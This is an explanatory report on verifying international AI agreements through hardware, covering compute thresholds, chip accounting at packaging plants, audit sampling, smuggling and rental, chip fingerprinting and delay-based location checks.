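# Using the Physical Properties of AI Hardware to Verify Arms Control Agreements

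## What hardware can reveal about compliance

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence about whether a party is keeping an agreement. States that limit their missiles or open their nuclear plants to inspectors depend on it because each fears that it will comply while the other cheats. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked how states could verify limits on building very capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems or on using AI in weapons. Most of their proposals focus on hardware: the chips that carry out the calculations, the buildings that house them, and the drones or other machines that an AI program might steer. The verifier is the state or body that checks compliance, and the inspected party is the state or company being checked.

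### Why software gives an inspector so little

An AI model is physically a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to its input. Anyone who has the file can easily copy it, so a count of model files, unlike a count of missiles, could be out of date within an hour of the inspector leaving.

Inspecting the model file does not help much either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models directly, because techniques for understanding how models work internally are still inadequate. Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies three further difficulties with military systems, which are complexity, invisibility and secrecy. Machine learning produces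 code that people cannot read, a running algorithm leaves no visible mark on the machine, and states and firms guard their algorithms closely. A drone that picks its own targets may look exactly like one that a soldier steers. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers verification challenging for any software-based military capability, but achievable by several possible methods.

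Developers produce or change a model by training it, which adjusts the model's weights step by step to fit vast amounts of data. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Both consist of enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations on real numbers. One such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs each second. Developers do this work on AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors designed for large parallel calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. Fast network links join thousands of these chips in a data centre, an industrial building with heavy power and cooling equipment. The calculating capacity the chips provide is called compute.

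Compute matters to a verifier because the most capable models have needed so much of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to develop notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. The computing power that a given sum could buy doubled only about every two years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and building larger clusters, so progress in software left a growing physical trace. They had good reason to do this, because researchers have found "scaling laws", by which basic measures of a model's performance improve smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. These laws are less reliable for predicting when a particular skill will appear.

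Training is also the stage at which a model is easiest to detect. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips. Thieves can also steal its weights and run them elsewhere, so a verifier who waits until training is over has to search for a small group of chips that may be anywhere.

The idea of checking AI through its hardware developed over about five years. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford, listed easy, public and rapid verification among the conditions that would favour cooperation between states, and called for technical research to improve it. Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed that inspectors look for AI chips inside military machines. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) focused on large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Shavit's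 paper for two of the field's standard proposals: tracking each chip from the factory to its data centre, and rerunning declared work to check the declaration.

### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing AI through compute because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Each of these four properties helps a verifier in a different way.

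Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the data centres that held such clusters in early 2024 could cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. A verifier can look for these buildings with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence and need no permission from the inspected party. However, a state might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Most large data centres also hold general-purpose computers, so a satellite image of one proves little about AI. Even if the building does hold an AI cluster, the image does not show which model is being trained there.

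AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. Capacity in use by one person is also unavailable to others. Published algorithms have neither property, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Because chips are excludable, a verifier can question the holder of each one, and an agreement can threaten violators with the loss of access to chips. Cloud computing complicates this because most AI development runs on rented chips that the customer reaches over a network. The holder and the user are then different parties, so a register of chip owners doesn't identify the users.

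Compute is quantifiable, so negotiators can write a limit on it as a number. Inspectors can count chips, and each type of chip has measurable specifications, such as operations per second, memory and the speed of its links to other chips. A verifier can use the chip count and specifications to calculate the most computation a site could have done in a given time. Scientific talent can't be measured comparably, and citation counts are about the best measure available.

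A verifier could record advanced AI chips at the handful of plants that make them instead of hunting for them afterwards. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Unlike chips' need for space and power, which follows from physics, this concentration is a feature of the present market, and Sastry and colleagues accept that it could change.

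In the 2024 paper's comparison of the inputs to AI, compute rates high on all four properties, while data, algorithms and talent rate high on none. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. A brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board repeats the properties, but it draws on that paper and does not test them independently.

Arms control requires more than being able to see and count a thing. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assess technologies that states might want to limit by two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones or, in an AI agreement, forbidden uses from permitted ones. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. When uses are hard to distinguish, a verifier must inspect more closely. Deep integration makes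 that inspection harder for states to accept, because the inspector will also see much that is unrelated to the agreement.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a contrast between missiles and biology. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents and may stand in a plant full of trade secrets. Arms control has a poor record with technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose unrelated secrets. American and Soviet negotiators held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 without result. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and inspections would have exposed other military and commercial systems.

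Daley places advanced compute between the silo and the fermenter. A training cluster is a visible industrial installation, but it may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed within a limit, a verifier might ask for chip inventories, wiring, utilisation and network traffic, which would also show how fast a state can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks lie. Compute therefore does badly on integration. How it does on distinguishability depends on where negotiators draw the line. A verifier can learn very little from hardware about what a model is for, but a good deal about how much computation went into it, which is why so many proposals define the forbidden activity by the amount of computation it uses.

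### From a threshold to chips and days

A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement's rule applies. Suppose that the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP and to let each other monitor it. Daley analyzes a similar agreement, without giving a figure for the threshold, and explains that rivals might accept it because both could keep developing AI and each would have warning of what the other was doing. The agreement holds only while neither side expects a short lead to turn into lasting dominance, since a state that expected this would lose by giving warning.

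A FLOP figure is invisible to a satellite or an inspector, so the verifier has to turn it into chips and time:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds of running

Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so they run below their peak speed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve in practice. If an H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40%, 10,000 of them deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP. The table repeats this calculation for other thresholds. Its power figures are scaled from Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100).

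| Threshold | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 29 days | Approximate power draw of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 days | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 10,000 | 10 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 7.9 years | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW |

The example agreement thus becomes a rule about installations of a certain size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a 2025 price for a smaller batch of H100s. At that price, ten thousand would cost roughly $310 million, and few organisations spend that much without leaving traces. The installation would be a tenth as large at 10^24 FLOP and ten times as large at 10^26 FLOP.

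However, fewer chips can do the same computation over a longer time, which makes the translation less firm than the table suggests. A thousand H100s also reach 10^25 FLOP if they run for about nine and a half months, so a cluster's small size alone doesn't make it harmless, and an agreement has to specify the period over which it counts compute. A site with 100,000 chips, by contrast, passes the threshold in under three days, so a monthly report would come far too late. Daley observes that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

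The estimate also depends on how fully the chips are used. At full utilisation, 10,000 chips would need less than 12 days instead of 29, so a cautious verifier would use that figure to calculate the most the site could have done. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers. Because developers increasingly train this way, Sastry and colleagues prefer to count operations per second rather than only floating-point operations. A treaty that gave a FLOP figure without saying which operations count would invite disputes.

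Proposals disagree widely about how large a training run to allow. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that four name a threshold. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the limit at 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, in *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), both set it at 10^27. The highest of these limits is a thousand times the lowest, which is the difference between a cluster of 1,000 chips and one of a million.

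Several proposals add a second, lower threshold, above which a training run needs a licence or monitoring. Miotti and Aguirre set theirs at 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the example agreement, and Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^22. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They argue that this uncertainty calls for a low limit, even though some models existing in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, exceeded the threshold for their ban.

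Some of the proposals limit the hardware itself as well as total compute. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. On the assumptions above, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to reach the ban at 10^24. A secret cluster just under the limit could therefore break the monitoring rule quickly, but it could not reach the ban in any useful time. Miotti's proposal caps processing speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10,000 H100s at peak. A cluster running constantly at the cap would take more than three years to reach his ban at 10^27 FLOP. Hardware limits are easier to check than limits on total compute because an inspector can verify the number of chips in a single visit, whereas verifying total compute requires knowing what the chips did every day.

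A compute threshold is a proxy for the dangerous capabilities that worry the parties. As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less compute, so more systems with that capability fall below a fixed threshold. Daley also points out that some recent models gain new abilities by computing for longer at inference, with no new training run to declare. In his account, the threshold applies to a warning sign that inspectors can feasibly monitor, and the parties would have to revise it as the technology changed.

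### Three problems for the verifier, and a fourth

Whatever the threshold, an agreement works only if the verifier can account for every collection of chips large enough to cross it. Following Scher and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten divide this requirement into three problems: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and monitoring known ones.

If the United States declares 50 data centres on joining the example agreement, China has to verify that chips leaving the factories from then on go to declared sites, that no undeclared data centre is full of chips bought years earlier, and that the declared sites are running the workloads (the jobs a set of chips is doing) that their operators report. The United States has to verify the same things in China. The concentrated supply chain helps the verifier track new chips, and detectability helps it search for hidden ones. At the declared sites,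 the verifier relies on compute being quantifiable. Excludability gives the parties a remedy, because they can switch off chips whose use nobody can explain.

The tasks depend on one another. If tracking works from the first day, the search for hidden chips only has to cover a fixed stock of aging chips. If the search fails, tracking and monitoring cover only the compute that the parties choose to show. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search the weakest of the three tasks, and they find that the eight proposals pay more attention to monitoring known chips than to the other two.

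Nuclear history supports their concern. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, designed its safeguards around the facilities that states declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s. The review also reports that each of the weapons programmes involved was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Inspectors in those cases had much more time than an AI verifier would have to detect a 29-day training run.

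Koopmanschap and Barten's division covers only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors. They do not examine legal or commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Other countries also have chips, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. The example agreement would therefore need the help of states that had not signed it.

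Weapons and robots pose a fourth problem, which a compute threshold does almost nothing to address. A drone that selects its own targets runs a trained model, perhaps a small and specialised one, on hardware it carries. Training that model may have taken far less than 10^25 FLOP, and Sastry and colleagues say that such small-scale military uses probably need approaches beyond compute governance. Mittelsteadt instead asks whether a given machine contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI could control, especially the use of force. Hardware can still supply evidence, since an inspector may be able to find the AI chip and trace which subsystems it controls, but that evidence is inside a machine its owner has strong reasons to keep closed.

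## Counting chips from the factory onward

A verifier that wants to record AI chips as they are made has to choose where in the supply chain to count them. The choice matters because some plants handle almost only AI chips, while others also make processors for phones and laptops.

### From wafer to server

Production starts with lithography. A machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, and repeats this layer by layer until the wafer carries many identical circuits, called dies. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML has a monopoly on the machines that use it.

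Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips. TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for chips of every kind was lower, at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce. Samsung had 5.9% of that broader market and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

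The logic die does the arithmetic, but ordinary memory can't supply it with data fast enough, so manufacturers stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three companies supply nearly all of it. SK hynix took 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research data in The Tribune's *Samsung narrows SK hynix HBM lead as HBM4 shipments accelerate*.

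The next step is advanced packaging, in which a plant places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer full of wiring. TSMC dominates this step too, with a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. Epoch AI estimates that plants fabricate the logic die about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package it with the memory about eight weeks before.

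Server manufacturers then mount the finished chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Nvidia often sells through these manufacturers and other distributors, as Epoch AI notes, so its sales records may not show which company ends up with a chip.

### Why packaging and memory are good places to count

AI uses a larger share of the world's supply of some chip components than others. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90% of the world's HBM, by value, and a similarly large share of CoWoS capacity. Their share of advanced logic dies was only about 12%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists phones, personal computers and network equipment among the other uses of advanced logic. An inspector who counted dies in a TSMC fabrication plant would mostly see products that no AI agreement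 covers, along with the trade secrets of the firms that designed them. In the packaging plant, nearly everything on the CoWoS line is an AI chip. Inspectors would also have fewer wafers to count there, since roughly 600,000 wafers were packaged in 2025, compared with more than three million advanced logic wafers produced.

Packaging and memory counts also cover chips from every designer. A verifier who relied on Nvidia's records would see a shrinking part of the market. TrendForce expects Nvidia's share of HBM demand to fall from 66% in 2025 to 58% in 2026 as Google, Amazon and others order more chips of their own design, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia's weakening AI chip dominance to benefit Samsung* (2026).

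Inspectors can check the two counts against each other. Suppose the memory makers report sending eight million stacks to packaging plants in one quarter, and each chip takes eight. The plants should then produce a million chips. If they declare only 900,000, inspectors can ask to see the remaining 800,000 stacks, whether stored or scrapped. To hide a chip, a cheat would have to falsify the records of two companies, which at present are usually in different countries.

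This check needs details that the industry does not publish. Memory per chip varies (Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes and its H200 has 141), so the plants would have to declare output by chip type. They would also have to reveal how many units fail, which Epoch AI can only estimate from outside. The memory count would miss any accelerator that uses another kind of memory.

The counting work would also grow quickly. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a newer manufacturing process, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced logic production, which would make fabrication plants a more useful place to count as well.

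### Keeping the books

Suppose a packaging plant finishes a batch of 10,000 chips, enough to reach the example agreement's threshold in 29 days. The plant declares the batch, the memory it used and the units it scrapped. It gives each chip a serial number, ideally tied to an identity that nobody can copy onto another chip, and each one has its own entry in a register. The sender and recipient both report each transfer, first when the batch goes to a server maker and again when the servers go to a data centre in Texas.

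Koopmanschap and Barten describe two rules that would support such a register. The authorities would presume that any transfer to a destination outside the monitoring regime is forbidden, and they would halt production at any plant if inspectors could not track its output.

Inspectors then visit the data centre to see whether the chips are there, and the verifier reconciles the count with the register:

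chips missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed − chips counted

If the site started the year with 10,000 chips, received 2,000, returned 500 to the manufacturer and destroyed 100, it should hold 11,400. An inspector who counts 11,350 would ask about the 50 missing chips.

Chips are easiest to lose while they are moving from one recorded holder to the next. Nvidia and other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Epoch AI reports that weeks or months can then pass before a cluster starts running. A register therefore needs a separate category for chips in transit, with a deadline after which someone has to explain why they have not arrived.

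Reconciliation is most convincing when two parties with no reason to collude keep separate records of the same shipment. Customs statistics already allow a crude version of this check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls this mismatch consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, since two customs offices may classify or value the same goods differently. The figures are also in dollars, so investigators can't use them to identify which chips moved, as they could with serial numbers.

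### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have used this kind of accounting for decades. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how a nuclear plant counts and measures all the material it holds and sends the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of types, quantities, forms and locations. The agency compares the list with what its inspectors find and calculates whether any material is missing. It also checks both against outside information, such as news reports and tips from other states.

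Krawec's equivalent for AI is a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report", in which a data centre lists its chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, network gear and cooling equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect. Nuclear plants have to measure powders, gases and solutions, and every measurement has some error. Chips can be counted exactly, so if the count is 50 short of the records, somebody has broken, lost or taken 50 chips.

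Most of the other differences make the nuclear inspector's job easier. Plutonium gives off radiation that an instrument can recognise, but chips look much alike, so the inspector has to rely on a label or an electronic identity. The amount of fissile material in a bomb hardly changes from year to year, but the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a loss that inspectors dismissed one year may matter the next. The IAEA reviews each state roughly once a year, but 10,000 missing chips could finish the example agreement's training run in a month. Customers can also use rented chips in another country over a network, which is impossible with uranium.

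### How many chips an auditor has to check

Inspectors can't check every chip in a large country, but they can detect a large gap by checking a small random sample. Suppose that 1% of the chips on a register are missing. Each chip the inspectors pick from the register then has a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance that all 300 chips in a sample are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The United States declares 50 data centres in the example agreement, so they would check an average of six chips per site.

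If a fraction p of the register is missing, the number of checks n needed for the same confidence follows from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives n ≈ 3/p

Detecting a tenfold smaller diversion therefore requires a tenfold larger sample. The table gives sample sizes for a register of one million H100s and shows how long the missing chips would take to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

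| Chips missing | Share of register | Checks needed for 95% confidence | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 7.9 years |
| 16 | 0.0016% | about 170,000 | 50 years |

(In the last row the sample is so large that the short formula overstates it, so the figure allows for the fact that inspectors would not draw the same chip twice.)

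For an agreement at 10^25 FLOP, the table is fairly encouraging, because the diversions an audit is likely to miss are too small to break the rule quickly. At the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 1,000 chips could reach the limit in 29 days, and the audit would need 3,000 checks. Sampling is impractical for enforcing their proposed ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, because inspectors would have to check almost a fifth of all the chips on the register.

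A larger register also makes missing chips harder to find. If it held 14 million chips, 10,000 missing ones would make up only 0.07% of it, and inspectors would need about 4,300 checks to find a gap. Taking the chips in small lots over several years would not help a cheat as long as the entries stay open in the register, because ten thefts of 1,000 leave the same gap as one theft of 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the verifier draws the sample and that the operator can't prepare for it. An operator with a few days' notice could move chips from one site to another ahead of the inspectors, or show them the same chip under two ID numbers. Inspectors would need to visit several sites at once and confirm each chip's identity, which is a separate technical problem. They would also have to see broken chips before removing them from the count, because otherwise a thief could report stolen chips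 as broken.

Even a flawless audit of this kind covers only registered chips. Inspectors can also pick chips in a data centre and check whether they are in the register, but only at sites they are allowed to enter.

### How much of the existing stock has a known owner

There is no register of chips already sold, only estimates. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, can be tied to an owning company. The rest are listed under Chinese customers as a group (1.12 million) and "other" owners (3.36 million). Many of these other owners are smaller cloud companies that investigators could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that on the order of a million chips, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000, would remain unaccounted for.

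These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses for its totals, although Koopmanschap and Barten write of chips. Epoch divides a chip's peak speed at low precision by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An inspector needs the number of physical chips instead.

No one has tracked the chips to their owners, either. Epoch AI estimates ownership mostly from financial data. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. In April 2026 Epoch corrected an error that had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI 2026, list of changes), nearly as many as it assigned to China in total.

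At the end of 2025, the latest point in Epoch AI's ownership series, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. This concentration would help a verifier, who could cover most of the total by auditing five American companies. The verifier would still need to find out where the chips are, however, and in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, Epoch had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the stock.

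An agreement would have to begin with the parties declaring all the chips they already own, and a state that wanted a secret reserve would leave it out. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. If growth continued at close to that rate, a register of new chips that started at the packaging plant would soon cover most of the world's compute, even if nobody ever found the hidden chips. Those chips would still work, however, and until they wore out, 10,000 hidden H100s would reach the threshold as fast as 10,000 registered ones.

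### Smuggling and rental

US export controls give some idea of how many chips get past a state that tries to control where they go. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. The range is wide because the evidence is indirect, but even the low estimate is 29 times the size of the cluster in the example agreement.

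The investigation of Megaspeed International shows how slowly investigators can work without a register of chips. US authorities suspect the Singapore-based company, which rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month, and American agents and Singapore's police checked its sites together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry, which was still open in November 2026. Singapore has looked into whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers that went to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips then left for other countries.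 If each chip had a serial number and each transfer had to be reported, inspectors could have asked Megaspeed to produce particular chips on a particular day.

In November 2026 the US government issued a rule that imposes additional licensing requirements on chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule describes these countries as presenting a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chip tracking is still a proposal in the Senate.

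The same rules address remote rental, which needs no smuggling. A Chinese company can train a model on chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre, and a chip register would show nothing wrong. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries must now identify their end users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had argued that the US government needs such a requirement to know how China uses compute.

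OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and Epoch AI's ownership data attribute it to the cloud companies that supply them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate estimates, published in September 2026, of who uses the chips, but these cover only five large developers. To check the example agreement, a verifier would need the chip register and also the cloud companies' customer records, which are more commercially sensitive than a list of serial numbers.

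### Two supply chains

The tracking schemes depend on a supply chain that runs through Taiwan and South Korea, but China is building its own. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, and the foreign share to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21%. Beijing has capped the number of Nvidia H200s that Chinese companies may buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute when measured by rated speed, though rated speed may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

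Memory may follow. The Chinese company CXMT had 9% of the world market for DRAM, the broad class of memory that includes HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). It plans a second factory in Beijing that would bring its wafer output close to Samsung's, and analysts quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) are watching how much of its new money goes into HBM. Chinese firms have also bought memory abroad. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before US controls ended that trade. A memory count that started later would miss those stacks, which would be enough for about 875,000 chips at eight stacks per chip.

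In principle, a second supply chain in China only adds more plants to inspect. Chinese chips also need logic dies, memory and packaging, so the same accounting applies to them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can yet build a covert plant for frontier AI chips, because the plants are too large and complex, so inspectors would know where to go. China could also offer access to its own plants in return for access to the other side's suppliers, which might make a deal easier to reach.

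But a supply chain entirely inside China would be harder to check than the existing one. In the existing chain, a Korean company ships memory to a Taiwanese company that packages it for an American one, and each keeps its own accounts for its own reasons. In China, a single government would have authority over all the accounts, so agreement between the memory count and the chip count would be much weaker evidence. American inspectors would have to watch the production lines themselves.

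The plants China most needs to watch are in Taiwan, which it claims as its own territory, and in South Korea, which is not a party to the example agreement. A treaty between the United States and China would not by itself give Chinese inspectors access to them.

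## Confirming a chip's identity and location

A register lists which chips should exist and who should hold them, but someone still has to match each entry to a real chip. A printed serial number is poor evidence because anyone can print the same number on a second chip. If a verifier could confirm a chip's identity and rough location over a network, it could check every chip on the register every day instead of sending inspectors to check a sample of 300.

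### A secret key in the chip

The usual way to identify a chip remotely uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The manufacturer stores one of them, the secret key, inside the chip. It publishes the other, the public key, with a certificate tying it to that chip. Signing a message requires the secret key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

The verifier sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key in the register. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot pass the check by replaying an old reply. A signed statement like this about a device's identity or state is called an attestation.

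The method fails if somebody copies the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia's keys are part of Confidential Compute, a security feature that Nvidia did not design to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. A smuggler has unlimited physical access, and with a copied key he could move the chip abroad and leave a substitute device in the declared data centre to sign the challenges. The paper treats this as a possibility and does not report that anyone has extracted a key from an H200.

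### Fingerprints from manufacturing differences

No two chips are exactly alike, even when they share a design. Signals take slightly longer to cross a circuit on one chip than the same circuit on another, and transistors switch at slightly different voltages. A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns such differences into an identifier. The manufacturer can neither predict nor control these differences, according to *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026), so in principle nobody can make a second chip with the same identifier. However, the measurements are noisy because temperature, supply voltage and age also affect the circuits.

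Tee and Happel wrote a program that takes a fingerprint from Nvidia's H200 chip without any extra equipment. An H200 contains more than a hundred small processors that work in parallel. The program makes them race to read a shared counter and increase it by one, so the first to arrive might read 40, the next 41 and so on. The order of arrival depends partly on tiny physical differences. After many rounds, the numbers that each processor read form the fingerprint.

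A single fingerprint per chip would be as easy to record and replay as a serial number. The verifier therefore gives the program a number, called a seed, that sets the participants in each round and how long they wait before starting. A different seed gives a different fingerprint from the same chip. Before a chip is sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. Later, it would send one of those seeds as a challenge and compare the result with the record.

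The researchers rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chips from the other two by finding the closest match. With a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match of two runs, they made no mistakes.

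That is a good result for a first attempt, but it comes from only 24 chips. The 95% confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5%, which would mean 150 errors at a site with 10,000 chips. A register of a million chips would also contain many more near-matches. Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip at that scale, and they have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use.

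Recording enough fingerprints to check a chip daily for five years would also occupy the chip for nearly 12 hours. The verifier would need 1,825 seeds to avoid reusing one, with eight runs per seed and about 2.9 seconds per run.

Other work supports the basic idea, though on even fewer chips. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compares two chips of the same model by how long each small processor takes to reach a shared memory. The averages were almost identical, but the patterns differed enough for a program to tell the chips apart every time. Part of the difference probably arises because Nvidia switches off two of the 144 small processors in each L40, and the choice varies between chips. Only 10,296 such pairs are possible, so this feature alone could not distinguish millions of chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud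 GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that similar patterns barely changed under heavy load, but its two chips were different models.

### Measuring distance by delay

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), which draws on a report in IEEE Spectrum, compares chip tracking to Apple's Find My service, but a smuggler, unlike most phone owners, does not want the device to report its true position. Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rejects satellite positioning for this reason. Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but a cheat can fake the signals with about $200 of equipment, and the real signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. Locating a chip from nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi networks has similar weaknesses and usually requires an extra antenna.

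Brass and Aarne prefer to measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. A trusted server in a known place sends a challenge and starts a clock. The chip signs the challenge and sends it back, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to make the journey twice, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

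If the signal travels through optical fibre, a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a verifier who wanted a limit for every kind of link would allow for 300 km of signal travel per millisecond.

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance over fibre | Greatest distance over any link |
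|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

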